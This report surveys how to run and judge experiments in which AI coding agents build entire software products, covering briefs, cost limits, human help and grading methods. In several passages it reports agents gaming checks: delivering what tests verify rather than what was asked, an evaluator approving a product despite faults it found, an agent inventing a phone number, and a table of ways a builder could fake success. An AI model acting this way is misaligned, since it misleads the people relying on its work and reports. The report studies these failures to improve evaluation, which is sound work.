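Epoch AI's main example is gotree, a program for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that a programmer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild it. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. This still counted as a failure under the benchmark's strict rule, because even the best versions failed one of the 2,001 tests, on a rarely used command for editing dates. A biologist would probably never notice the error, so a usable product can fail under this rule.

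The models had probably seen the original programs' code in training. Epoch AI checked for memorisation and found that the models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some they apparently had memorised. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain most of the results, but it may have helped.

Newer models still fail at some closed briefs. In Vals AI's *Code Migration*, agents translate existing programs into another programming language, for example from COBOL to Java. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 67.7% at about $44 per test, followed by Claude Opus 5, with 57.5% at about $61 per test.

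A closed brief also measures only what its tests cover. For *Building to the Test* (2026), researchers gave agents a working data table for web pages and asked them to rebuild it in a different framework, as a library that other programmers could reuse. The 222 tests had to run on a demonstration page, because a library does nothing visible until somebody uses it. An agent could get that page right and still deliver a library that nobody else could use. The paper concludes that coding agents deliver what is checked rather than what was requested.

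### Why cheap checks make long projects possible

In early 2026, an AI safety researcher had agents work mostly alone on two large software projects. The researcher judged that the agents did 3 to 12 months of useful human work. One product seemed to match or beat a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free program of its kind. Code quality was low, although the researcher later found methods that would probably have made it acceptable.

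The researcher helped the agents by spending one to two hours writing guidance on what to pursue, how to measure progress and what infrastructure to use. Much of this guidance was reused on other projects. During the runs, the researcher also reminded the agents which measures mattered most, told them to continue when they stopped too early, and asked them to tidy the code, though the instructions already covered this. The researcher didn't reveal what the two products were, so outsiders can't check the estimate of 3 to 12 months.

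The researcher thinks the agents succeeded because they could easily check their results. An agent can write tests, see which ones fail, repair the code and run the tests again. A bad decision then wastes some time but doesn't ruin the project, because a later test exposes it. Easy checks also help before the run, because AI companies can more easily train models on tasks that a program can grade.

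A simple calculation shows how much tests can matter. Suppose a project has 500 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. Without any checks, it would get all 500 right in less than 1% of attempts (0.99⁵⁰⁰). Now suppose an equally skilled agent has tests that catch 95% of its mistakes, and it repairs every mistake they catch. The rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.05% per step, and the agent finishes without an error in about 78% of attempts (0.9995⁵⁰⁰).

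The researcher limited the claim to software that is easy to check and doesn't require new ideas. In March, the researcher guessed that agents could complete such tasks half the time, even when the work would take a person between a month and several years. But the researcher expected that even at the end of 2026, agents would succeed 90% of the time only on tasks that take a person hours or days. Agents also did much worse on a third project, improving something that experts had already optimised. They made between a few days' and a bit over a week's progress, mostly because they were poor at finding good ideas and spent their time on small adjustments.

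A reader objected that measuring these projects in months overstates their difficulty. The reader argued that a very large team of programmers, each staying only a few days, could copy an existing program without anyone understanding all of it. Each newcomer could pick a failing test, run the original to see what should happen, write the missing code and check that nothing else broke. On this view, the project is a long series of short tasks, and agents have shown that they can do a few days' work at a time. The reader expected such a team to make many mistakes where there were no tests and to leave code that was hard to maintain, and thought agents' copies had the same faults.

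The researcher broadly agreed, and accepted that on this measure the limit might be only a few days. But they thought that even an agent with a limit of about a week could speed up AI research a lot, though they were unsure how much of that research can be done in such small pieces. Agents may also suit such work better than people do, since they can quickly take in the state of a complicated project if somebody has written it down.

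Carlini's compiler closely fits the reader's description. The agents built it over many separate sessions and had GCC to check against, and new features eventually kept breaking old ones. Both sides of this exchange can be right, because agents can finish some very large projects, but those projects are weak evidence that they could finish one that is harder to divide into parts.

### What gets lost between tasks

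Steve Newman, a programmer who co-founded two software companies, argues that most large projects don't divide easily. *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, his late 2025 essay in Second Thoughts, compares two products.

One was Writely, which later became Google Docs. Three people built its first version in about four months, or one person-year. They could keep the whole system in their heads, fixed problems as they came up and didn't worry about the long-term effects of their decisions. The other was Scalyr, a service for analysing huge volumes of log files, which took dozens of engineers ten years, or roughly 100 person-years. Fixing its faults one at a time would have been hopeless, so the engineers had to spot patterns and find single changes that removed a whole category of faults. Midway through, Scalyr lost its largest customer. After months of discussion, the company decided that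 its real advantage was processing data quickly and cheaply, and spent several years rebuilding the product around that.

Newman's main point is that finishing a task teaches a programmer a little more about the problem, and twenty such small lessons may eventually show that the whole approach is wrong. If a separate agent does each task and then loses its memory, nobody accumulates the lessons needed to notice this.

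This argument has little bearing on copying a program, because the original's designers have already learned those lessons. It matters more for open briefs, where the agent may discover halfway through that it is building the wrong thing. Still, Newman's evidence is personal experience with two human projects, and agents may not need the same skills. Agents can write notes for their successors, and Rašić's browser has grown to about 400,000 lines without maintenance trouble so far. Nearly all the products in autonomous-build experiments are closer in size to Writely than to Scalyr, so Newman's argument doesn't imply that they will fail.

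Newman also estimated that AI wouldn't manage 100-person-year projects until about 2035. That estimate is out of date, at least for work that is easy to check. It started from models that succeeded half the time on tasks of about two hours, while even the lowest estimate for gotree is two weeks, or roughly 80 hours.

### Finding out what the client wants

In the middle of the range, somebody knows what the product should do but has told the agent only part of it. *ICAE-Bench* creates this situation for 480 projects in 12 programming languages. The researchers started with existing open-source software and wrote a complete requirements document for each project, averaging about 6,800 tokens. They then cut each document to a request of about 280 tokens and gave the missing details to a simulated user. This user is a language model that can only pass on answers the researchers prepared. The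 agent may ask it up to 16 questions.

The request is vague, but the marking is as strict as for a closed brief. Most of the tests are hidden, and they check for the original software's behaviour, so an agent that guesses a different but sensible behaviour fails. The benchmark therefore measures whether an agent discovers and implements somebody else's decisions, not whether it would make good decisions itself.

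Claude Opus 4.8 did best, passing 38.2% of the test cases, one percentage point more than GPT-5.5. Depending on the model, only 1 to 13 of the 480 products passed every test.

The researchers also compared several versions of the brief on the same 50 smaller projects, which can isolate the effect of openness. Four of the six models did best with the complete document. Those four still did worse when the researchers gave them the short request with all the simulated user's answers added, even though the agent then didn't need to ask anything. So besides asking the right questions, the agent has to combine scattered answers into a coherent plan and remember them while it builds.

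Agents benefited most from information they could run. One model, GLM-5.1, passed 37.4% of the cases when it had to ask for example tests, and 61.8% when the researchers put the same examples in its folder as files ready to run. It learned slightly fewer of the hidden requirements with the files, so extra information can't explain the gain. This is the best experimental support for the idea that agents do well when they can easily check their work, although it comes from one model and small projects. Allowing more questions helped less, with the model passing 22.9% of the cases when allowed 8 questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24.

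*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a job closer to a consultant's, building an automated customer-service assistant for an airline, a shop, a telecoms company or a bank. Instead of a specification, the agent gets the business's records, such as handbooks, emails, spreadsheets, screenshots and recorded calls, some of which contradict each other. In some tasks, only a simulated client knows 20 to 25 of the requirements. The agent must also keep the assistant's running costs within a limit. Simulated customers then talk to the finished assistant, and the score is the share of their requests it handles correctly, minus a penalty for exceeding the cost limit.

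The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, scored 23.9%. An expert working with a model scored 82.2%, which shows that the tasks are possible. But this expert had helped write the benchmark and knew all the requirements, so the gap doesn't show how much better than the agent an ordinary developer would do.

The average also hides large differences between businesses:

| Business | Tasks | Separate facts in its rules | Claude Opus 5's score |
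|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 6 | 119 | 72.8% |
| Airline | 6 | 85 | 55.9% |
| Telecoms company | 6 | 155 | 48.2% |
| Bank | 35 | 2,969 | 5.9% |

If the four businesses had counted equally, Opus 5 would have scored about 46%. Agents were fairly good at piecing together a small business's rules but very bad at doing the same for a bank, partly because they searched the bank's records for keywords instead of reading them. In the tasks that covered the whole bank, each agent opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files.

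The agents also hardly talked to the client. Messages to the client made up 0.3% of everything they did, and no agent asked more than about four questions in the tasks Shi and colleagues examined closely. One agent searched three times for a missing memo on the minimum deposit, then decided the gap was part of the task. The client would have told it the amount, $2,500, if it had asked. Another wrote its questions in a planning file and never sent them.

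On tasks with a client, builds scored 0.50 on average when the agent asked at least four questions and 0.16 when it asked none. Asking probably helped, but this comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, so the agents that asked may also have been better in other ways or had easier tasks.

A small change to the brief could also have a large effect. In a separate test on the telecoms tasks, Shi and colleagues added one line suggesting how to structure the assistant, and the score rose from 31% to 67%. The agents were evidently able to build the better design, but without the hint they didn't think of it or didn't try it. Such hints are worth including when the goal is a good product, but a test of whether an agent can design one should leave them out.

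### Turning one sentence into a plan

With an open brief, there is no predetermined right answer for an agent to look up. The harness behind Anthropic's retro game maker divides this problem among a planner, a builder and an evaluator. The planner writes a specification. For each stage, the builder proposes what to build and how to test it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal until the two agree. The builder then writes the code. The evaluator opens the program in a browser, clicks through it as a user would and marks it on features, function, design and code quality. If any mark is too low, the stage fails and the builder gets a list of faults.

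This arrangement makes the brief more specific as the work proceeds. By the third stage, the one-sentence request had become 27 criteria for the level editor alone. The builder could then test and repair its work much as it would if it were copying an existing program.

The game maker is the only product in Anthropic's account that was built both with and without this harness. An engineer gave the same model the same one-sentence prompt both times.

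| | Single agent | Planner, builder and evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Scope | Basic editors and a play mode | 16 planned features, including animation, sound and sharing |
| Playing a game | Characters ignored the controls | Characters moved, but could sink into platforms, and a high wall blocked the way |
| Ease of use | Much of the screen was empty, and users had to guess where to start | Better layout, but users still had to guess where to start |

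The more expensive product was clearly better, since it was the only one that let people play the games they made. But the comparison doesn't show why. The full harness had a plan, an independent tester and 22 times as much money, and any of these might have been enough to fix the controls. Each setup was also run only once. A useful further test would have given the single agent $200 as well, or several attempts at $9 each.

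Some decisions in the better product came from the engineer, not the agents. The engineer had told the planner to be ambitious and to look for places to add AI features, so the built-in assistant that helped users create levels is weak evidence of the model's own product judgement. In related work on web design, the engineer found that a phrase about "museum quality" in the grading criteria made the designs look more alike. The evaluator also needed several rounds of human work, because in early runs it found real faults, decided they didn't matter and approved the product.

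The value of each part of the harness also depends on the model. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer dropped the separate stages and had the evaluator check the product only after the builder had finished a full version. That simpler harness produced the music studio. The planner was still useful, because without it the builder started coding immediately and made a product with fewer features. The evaluator helped only with work that was difficult for the model and wasted money on the rest. It may help even less with the models of late 2026. The engineer didn't report a music studio built without the harness, so we don't know how much the harness contributed to that result.

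### How much should a brief fix?

The choice of brief can change which agent looks best. Ehrenberg (2026) explains in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* that Senior SWE-Bench, a test of harder programming tasks, scores the same work in two ways. The basic score leaves out taste and design preference, which the "tasteful" score includes. GPT-5.5 led on the basic score, with 56.8% to Claude Fable 5's 46.5%, but Fable 5 led on the tasteful score, with 29.1% to 15.9%. An experiment with a closed brief and automatic tests would have picked GPT-5.5, though a customer who cared about design might have preferred Fable 5.

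Open briefs are the only way to test whether an agent can decide what is worth building, but they make the products hard to compare. No common test could have ranked the seven products of the $100 race, for example. Closed briefs allow the same tests for every product, but the person who writes the brief has already made the interesting decisions. Experiment designers should at least publish the whole brief, because a "single prompt" of many thousands of lines, like Google's for its operating system, may leave the agents few decisions.

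A reasonable compromise is to fix the user and the core job and leave everything else to the agent. For example:

> Build a web application for a volunteer who runs a neighbourhood tool library with 150 members and 200 tools. The volunteer works alone on Saturday mornings, often with a queue at the desk. The volunteer must be able to lend a tool to a member, see who has it and when it is due, and record its return. A spreadsheet of the members and tools is in the folder. The application must start with one command on an ordinary laptop and keep its data after a restart. All other features, the design and the technology are up to you.

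Every product built from this brief must support the same few actions, so an evaluator can ask the same people to lend and return the same tools in each one. The queue at the desk is there to test judgement, since a thoughtful agent might make lending very fast, while a careless one might require six fields for every loan. The brief doesn't mention reminders, reservations or damaged tools, so the agent has to decide whether the volunteer needs them or they would only get in the way.

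The experimenter should also prepare for questions. An agent might reasonably ask whether a member can borrow several tools at once, and if only that agent gets an answer, it has a better brief than the others. The safest approach is to write the volunteer's answers to likely questions beforehand, as *ICAE-Bench* did for its simulated user, and to give each answer only to agents that ask for it. All the agents then have the same chance to learn what the volunteer wants, and the test also measures whether they ask good questions.

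## How should money, time and human help be limited and counted?

Suppose an experimenter gives the tool-library brief to two agents, one with an expensive model and one with a cheap one. The experimenter could limit each agent to $100, 50 million tokens, 500 steps or six hours. Each limit equalizes one of these quantities and lets the others vary, sometimes by a factor of ten, so the choice of limit can decide which agent looks better.

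### What each limit holds equal

When every agent has the same dollar limit, a cheap model can make up for weaker ability by working longer. But the result also depends on the harness. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost*, reports that researchers at Shandong University ran the same models in three harnesses on nearly 500 programming tasks. The most elaborate and the simplest harness had equivalent success rates, to within five percentage points, but the cost per task varied by up to a factor of three between harnesses using the same model. Under a tight dollar limit, an agent in a wasteful harness might run out of money with a third of the work done.

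A token limit doesn't change when prices do. But it counts all tokens equally, even though companies charge far more for some than for others. The amount of text in a token also varies between models. According to eesel AI's *Claude Fable 5.1 pricing*, newer Claude models split the same text into about 30% more tokens than models before Opus 4.7.

A step usually means one reply from the model. Steps are easy to count, but one agent may write a whole file in a step while another changes a single line. Later steps also require the model to process more text, because the harness normally sends the conversation so far with every request. If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the harness never shortens the conversation, the model processes about 10 million tokens in 100 steps and 40 million in 200.

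Hours matter to anyone waiting for the product, but they depend on the speed of a company's servers and on how many agents work at once. Carlini's sixteen agents could do sixteen hours of work in one. In Entrpi's *MiniMax-M3 on DeepSWE*, the agent had 90 minutes for each of 113 programming tasks, but the model's provider limited how often it could send requests, so Entrpi subtracted the waiting time. The success rate was 13.3%. It would have been 16.8% if Entrpi had counted four tasks that the agent solved after more than 90 minutes of work.

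*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) avoids this problem by limiting only the time that the agent's commands take to run. Delays from a slow server then don't count against the limit, but neither does the model's thinking time, which is unlimited.

The best agent under one limit may not be the best under another. *SWE-Effi* (2025) found a clear trade-off between doing well on a token budget and on a time budget. Setting several limits doesn't necessarily make a comparison fair. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), agents in one harness could use up to 120 commands, $5 and 40 minutes per request. The other harness had no built-in limit on commands or cost, so only the 40-minute limit applied to both.

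Dollars at list prices are probably the best main limit for a test of whole products, because the person paying for the product cares about cost. I could not justify using steps instead.

A second limit, on time, should be long enough that only a stuck agent reaches it. If the experimenter publishes each run's tokens, steps and hours, readers can recalculate the cost when prices change.

### How much work does $100 buy?

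AI companies charge one price for text a model reads and a higher price for text it writes. They give a large discount on cached input, which is text the model recently read and the company stored. Agents benefit a lot from this discount because they reread the conversation at every step.

The table uses list prices per million tokens from OpenAI and eesel AI's *Anthropic API pricing in 2026* (2026). The last two columns assume that 90% of an agent's tokens are reread input, 5% new input and 5% output.

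| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Tokens for $100 without the cache discount | Tokens for $100 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1.00 | $50 | 8.3 million | 26 million |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $0.25 | $50 | 8.3 million | 31 million |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | 42 million | 128 million |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 | $0.10 | $5 | 83 million | 256 million |

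With Astra, for example, a million tokens of this mixture cost $3.90: $0.90 for rereading, $0.50 for new input and $2.50 for output. At that rate, $100 buys about 26 million tokens. If all input were charged at full price, the same million tokens would cost $12.

The same money buys about eight times as many tokens from Haiku as from Fable, but closer to eleven times as much text, because Fable's tokens are shorter.

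Real bills can be higher because providers may charge extra for storing input and for long prompts. Anthropic charges 25% more than its normal input price to store new input for five minutes, or twice the normal price to store it for an hour. An agent that uses five-minute storage and waits ten minutes for a test may therefore have to pay to store the whole conversation again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same 25% surcharge, and a doubled input price for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens.

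Running several agents at once can also distort their costs, since one agent may benefit from text that another has just stored. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, correct for this by giving a run the discount only on text that its own previous request could have supplied. They then calculate the cost as:

cost = new input + *c* × cached input + *p* × output

Here *c* and *p* are prices relative to the price of new input. For Astra, *c* is 0.1 and *p* is 5. For Fable 5.1, *c* is 0.025, so $100 buys more tokens than it does with Astra, even though the two models have the same prices for new input and output.

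Flat subscriptions make the cost harder to state. Yotta Labs (2026) explains that several ChatGPT plans include Astra at no extra charge, up to a weekly or monthly message limit. Suppose a build uses 50 million Astra tokens and half the month's allowance on a $100 plan. Its cost could be $0 if the owner already had the plan, $50 for half the allowance, or $100 for the whole subscription. At list prices, with the mixture above, it would be $195.

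All four figures are defensible, but only the last can be compared with the cost of builds billed by the token. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed ten open-world evaluations, and the only cost given for two of them is a subscription of "$20–200/mo". Experimenters who use subscriptions should publish both the fee and what the same usage would have cost at list prices.

### Can agents manage their own budgets?

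Ramp Labs' *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* tested whether agents use fewer tokens when they can see how much of their budget is left. Ramp Labs' parent company, Ramp, sells software for controlling business spending, so it has an interest in the answer. GPT-5.4 fixed bugs from SWE-bench Verified in a very simple harness, with a limit of 50,000 tokens per task. The prompt included a running count of the tokens used and warned the model that it would fail the task if it exceeded the limit.

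No agent mentioned the budget in over 14,000 messages from several model families. Spending and success rates didn't change meaningfully, even when the researchers gave lower scores for using more tokens. They also gave the agent a tool for requesting a bigger budget, but it never used it in over 5,000 turns.

Then, when the agent reached the limit, the researchers made it choose whether to continue or give up. It continued 97% of the time when that was the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt presented the choices neutrally. This is weak evidence of bad judgement, because giving up meant failing the task and the agent faced no penalty for continuing. Ramp Labs acknowledges that the agent had no real incentive to stop.

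Another test removed this problem by having a separate model decide whether to approve each run. This controller was given the task, the tokens used, the files changed, and the tests and commands run so far. It scored one point for approving a run that would succeed and zero for approving one that would fail. A refusal always scored half a point, so the controller should have approved a run only if it estimated that success was more likely than failure. Half of the 100 test runs would have succeeded with more money, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

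Six models made the correct decision in 49% to 67% of cases, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did clearly better than guessing. When told each run's chance of success, all six were right every time. They could do the arithmetic but couldn't estimate that chance from the state of the work. They were also easily misled, and bad advice from a supposed colleague reduced GPT-5.4 Mini's accuracy to 6%.

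Ramp Labs writes that four of the six models approved almost every run, but its accuracy figures imply that each model approved between 53% and 59% of runs. So the controllers' main weakness was that they were poor at telling promising runs from hopeless ones, rather than that they approved too many.

Ramp Labs concludes that something other than the agent must control its spending. That is sound advice for experiments, but the controllers performed poorly, which suggests that a fixed limit in the harness is safer than a second model. A fixed limit also applies equally to every agent. Newer models may judge spending better than the ones tested, but the limit doesn't depend on their judgment.

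The evidence is mixed on whether to tell agents about the limit. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* gave agents a count of the commands they had used, because agents without one tended to spend the whole budget exploring and submit nothing. The agent in the App Store experiment, however, cut its hourly cost without being prompted.

Experiments also differ in whether they tell agents about the limit. *Scrouting* (2026) follows the official rules for a low-budget version of the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, under which agents are stopped after 50 model calls or $2 and are not told that a limit exists. In *OPAL* (2026), agents get one warning when they have used 80% of their turns, so they can get the code into a working state. A warning seems right for product tests, since a human developer would also know the budget.

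Agents can also waste money by continuing to work after they have finished. Yang and colleagues replayed about 6,000 bug-repair runs and checked the code at intermediate points. After its own tests first passed, the model Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands, which accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs in one harness and 66% in another. In the first harness, it usually submitted the same code it had when the tests passed.

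In a follow-up test, stopping once the same code had passed twice saved 23%, and the success rate fell by one percentage point. The researchers couldn't rule out a drop of more than two points. The rule would be riskier for whole products, where tests often pass despite large gaps, as they did with the rewritten "make".

### What should happen to unfinished work?

When an agent reaches its limit, the product may be nearly complete, badly broken or missing. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) counts a run that exhausts its budget as a failure. *EverydayBench* (2026) excludes runs interrupted by a timeout or a technical fault and repeats them until one finishes. Repeating a run is reasonable after a fault in the experimenter's equipment, but doing so after a timeout gives slow agents extra attempts and makes them look more reliable than they are.

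*OPAL* and the SWE-bench Pro rules grade whatever code exists when the agent reaches the limit. Counting only submitted work instead can change the ranking.

It is easy to see how that can happen. Suppose two agents each make 100 runs:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted and correct | 48 | 36 |
| Submitted but wrong | 12 | 4 |
| Not submitted, but the code works | 4 | 24 |
| Not submitted, and the code doesn't work | 36 | 36 |
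| Score for submitted work | 48% | 36% |
| Score for the code at the limit | 52% | 60% |

Agent A is better at recognising when to submit, but Agent B produces working code more often. A customer who receives the folder whether or not the agent submits would prefer B. A company that publishes an agent's work automatically might prefer A, because B often doesn't indicate that its work is ready.

Grading the final code can penalize an agent that had a working product but reached the limit while improving it, with half the files changed. Experimenters can solve this by letting agents mark a version as ready at any time and grading the last marked version. They can score the final state of the folder separately.

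*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) shows how to check whether the rule for grading runs that hit a time limit affects the conclusion. It compares methods of condensing a coding agent's memory, and nine runs reached the 90-minute limit. The researchers had decided beforehand to grade whatever those runs had committed. Under that rule, the leading method had 24 successes and two others had 12 and 13. Under two other reasonable rules, the leading method had 22 or 25 and the others had between 12 and 15. Every statistical test led to the same conclusion under all three rules.

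Some runs can't be graded, for instance because the experimenter lost the files. *AGIBenchmark*'s rule is to report the success rate as a range in such cases. If six of ten runs succeed, three fail and one is lost, the success rate is between 60% and 70%.

### One long run or several short ones?

An experimenter with $100 could pay for one long run or four runs at $25 each. In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, Dong and Shigida (2026) compared three ways of spending up to $2 per problem on 216 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. The first was a single agent run in which the model could write, execute and correct its code. The second was three separate agent runs, each with a third of the money. The last was to ask the model repeatedly for a complete solution, from scratch each time and without any tools.

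Asking a model repeatedly for new solutions solved the most problems for the same money, across all the models and difficulty levels. Agents often kept adjusting a slow or mistaken method, while a new attempt could start with a better idea. Long runs were also expensive because the agent kept rereading a growing conversation. On one problem the researchers examined closely, the agent's cost rose with nearly the square of the number of model calls.

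Dong and Shigida derive a rule for choosing between strategies. If one attempt at a strategy costs *c* dollars and succeeds with probability *p*, the best strategy for a large enough budget is the one with the highest value of −ln(1 − *p*)/*c*. This value measures how much each dollar reduces the chance that every attempt fails.

Suppose a $100 run succeeds 60% of the time and a $25 run succeeds 25% of the time. The rule gives 0.0092 for the $100 run and 0.0115 for the $25 run, so four $25 runs are better. The chance that at least one of the four succeeds is 68% (1 − 0.75⁴). If a $25 run succeeds only 15% of the time, that chance drops to 48%, and the single $100 run is better. The two options are equal when a $25 run succeeds about 20.5% of the time.

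The contest result may not carry over to products. Codeforces checks every answer, so one correct solution among many is enough. A person with four tool-library applications has to find the good one, and choosing at random would bring the 68% back down to 25%. A contest solution also fits in one reply, whereas a product may need a minimum amount of work before it does anything useful, so splitting the budget for a music studio across four attempts could produce four unfinished programs of little use.

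The rule also assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. But a model may be unable to complete some briefs however often it tries. If an agent always succeeds on half of a set of briefs and always fails on the rest, its success rate after four attempts at each is still 50%, whereas the formula for independent attempts would predict 94%. Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found a similar limit in bug repair, where retrying can help after a bad run but not when the model is unable to do the task.

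Dong and Shigida say that their findings don't diminish the value of agents in software engineering, and they tested only one agent harness. Their more general point, that a run can be too long to be cost-effective, still seems relevant to products. Testing it would require giving agents the same brief for either one $100 run or four $25 runs, and deciding in advance how to choose among the four products. The time and money spent choosing should count too, especially if a person has to try all four.

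### Which human help should be allowed?

Kapoor and colleagues recommend letting people help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and recording when, why and how they help. Experimenters first have to decide which ability they are testing. Creating a payment account is incidental to a test of whether an agent can write software, but it is part of a test of whether an agent can launch a business.

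A required approval is help that even a perfect agent would need, such as a login confirmation that Apple accepts only from a person. A rescue is help with something the agent should have found or done itself. In the App Store experiment, reminding the agent about login details it already had was a rescue. The same person might provide both within a minute, so the log should list them separately.

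The rules below would suit most product tests.

| Human action | Example | Allowed? | How to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required approval | Confirming a login or authorising a purchase | Yes | List it, with no penalty |
| Repair of the experiment's equipment | Restarting a crashed harness | Yes | List it and stop the clock |
| Answer about what the client wants | Whether members can borrow several tools at once | Yes, from answers written beforehand | List the question and answer |
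| Rescue | Pointing out a bug or telling the agent to change its method | Only if the rules say so | Grade the product before and after |
| Safety stop | Blocking unsolicited emails to strangers | Always | End the run and give the reason |

Saving a copy of the work just before a human rescues the agent is especially useful, because evaluators can grade what the agent built alone and the experimenter can still find out whether a little help would have been enough.

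For each action, the log should record the time, the agent's request if there was one, the exact words or commands the person used, the minutes it took, and the reason for the classification. Kapoor and colleagues treated a crash of the OpenClaw harness as an equipment fault. They describe this as a judgement call, and readers can disagree with it because they know what happened.

Approving a release can accidentally become a rescue if the person adds a hint, such as "are you sure the login works?" The safest reply is a plain yes or no. People should also answer all agents equally quickly, or stop the clock while an agent waits.

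Penalties for asking for help may have encouraged the App Store agent to invent a phone number. It is better to let agents make required requests without penalty and to check the log for things they should have asked about.

A broad label for the human role can't replace this record. Kapoor and colleagues label five of the ten evaluations in their survey "setup-only" and two "monitoring". They include Carlini's compiler under "monitoring", although Carlini's changes to the tests during the build were probably decisive.

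### Dry runs, failed attempts and logs

A dry run tests the harness, accounts and grading before the main run. Kapoor and colleagues recommend it because faults in the setup can contaminate the main result, and their own two dry runs exposed several problems in time to fix them. Trial runs can also show that a limit is too low. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026) raised its limit to 30 model replies after some trial runs reached a smaller one while the code was still improving.

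But a dry run on the real brief is also an attempt at it. If an experimenter changes the prompt after each failure and publishes the fifth run, the result reflects four rounds of revision on that brief. Practising on a different product avoids most of this problem. The tool-library experimenter could test the setup with a booking page for a village hall, then fix the prompt, limits and grading rules before running any agent on the real brief.

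The report should list every attempt at the real brief, including those the experimenter abandoned. Kapoor and colleagues warn that one success under favourable conditions is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go, and suggest adding measures such as the success rate per dollar where possible.

Setup labour should be counted separately from the cost of each run. At an illustrative rate of $75 an hour, the eight hours of preparation for the App Store experiment would have cost $600, compared with $25 for building and submitting the app. Kapoor and colleagues point out that setup is a substantial cost for an honest developer who publishes one app, but a spammer could spread it over thousands. Adding setup to the cost of a single run would hide that difference.

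They also released their full logs, which outsiders can use to check the researchers' claims and look for anything they missed. Published logs should include the prompts, all versions of the product and the record of human help, with passwords and personal data removed. Since people usually read logs after the run, Kapoor and colleagues also recommend a second agent that watches for problems as they occur. It should alert the experimenter but not advise the builder, because its advice would be another source of help.

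### Why one spending level isn't enough

A result from a $100 budget doesn't show whether $20 would have produced the same product or whether $200 would have produced a much better one. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting results in relation to cost because agents keep improving on many real tasks as more money is spent.

A step limit affects some agents more than others. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), agents write checks that test whether a program follows its specification. With a limit of 30 steps, two open-weight agents submitted checks for 68% and 77% of the tasks. With 50 steps, both submitted checks for 95%, but the quality of those checks didn't improve until the limit was raised from 50 to 80. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well at all three limits. Testing only at 30 steps would have made the open-weight agents look further behind than they were.

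Returns on extra spending can also fall sharply. A coding-tool developer's forum post, *Should coding-agent benchmarks report task shape, not only aggregate Pass@1?*, compares two effort settings on the DeepSWE tasks. The higher setting raised the average cost from $3.47 to $8.39 per task and the success rate from 69.4% to 72.7%. Each solved task cost about $5 at the lower setting, while each additional task solved at the higher setting cost about $149. The higher setting helped more when agents rewrote a whole program in another language, with gains of 4.8 to 13.5 points.

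For the tool library, an experimenter could save a copy of the product when spending reaches $10, $25, $50 and $100, and have people try all four copies. This is a version of Yang and colleagues' method. Each attempt would cost $100, compared with $185 for separate runs at the four levels.

The two designs measure different things if the agent knows its budget. An agent with $100 may spend the first $25 on a database and have no screens yet, while an agent with only $25 might start with a simple lending page. The saved copies show what a customer would have after stopping a $100 project early. To find out what a $25 budget can buy, the experimenter has to give some agents $25 from the start.

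## How should the finished products be judged?

The method used to judge the agents' versions of the tool library partly determines which ones are found to work and which is rated best. One judge might read the code, another might look at screenshots, and a third might try using the app to lend a drill and check it back in. The table compares seven common methods and gives the rough cost of using each on one small web application.

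| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Cost | How a builder could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Failures that the tester thought of in advance | Anything without a test, including looks and messy code | Days to write, almost nothing to rerun | Find leaked tests, or handle only the typical cases |
| Rubric applied by a person | Missing features and confusing screens | Rare faults and security holes | An hour or more | Add a shallow version of every likely feature |
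| Model judging code or screenshots | Missing code, poor layout | Whether the product works | Usually under a dollar | Write hollow code with confident comments |
| Agent operating the application | Broken buttons and interrupted tasks | Wrong results that look plausible | $0.26 to about $14 | Show a success message with nothing behind it |
| Blind comparison by users | Which product people prefer | Faults that appear after the trial | A few minutes per voter | Spend most of the budget on the first screen |
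| Expert code review | Security flaws and code that is hard to change | Whether users like the product | Hours of an expert's time | Bury weak parts in a large volume of tidy code |
| Real use or revenue | Whether anybody wants the product | Good products without publicity | Weeks or months | Buy the product, or pester strangers to buy it |

The builder's own tests aren't in the table because they tend to repeat its misunderstandings.

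### What passing the tests is worth

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 compares hidden tests with a person's review of the same work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a simple harness, attempted 18 jobs from two large open-source projects, such as adding a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per job, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed those developers' tests, which the agent had never seen, 38% of the time, though with so few jobs the true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 57%.

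The researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand and found none that the project could accept without substantial further work.

| Problem | Share of the 11 changes that failed the tests | Share of the 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
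| Other weaknesses in the code | 64% | 50% |

The researchers estimated that the four changes that passed would need another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time a developer had taken for the whole job. For all 15 changes, the average was 42 minutes.

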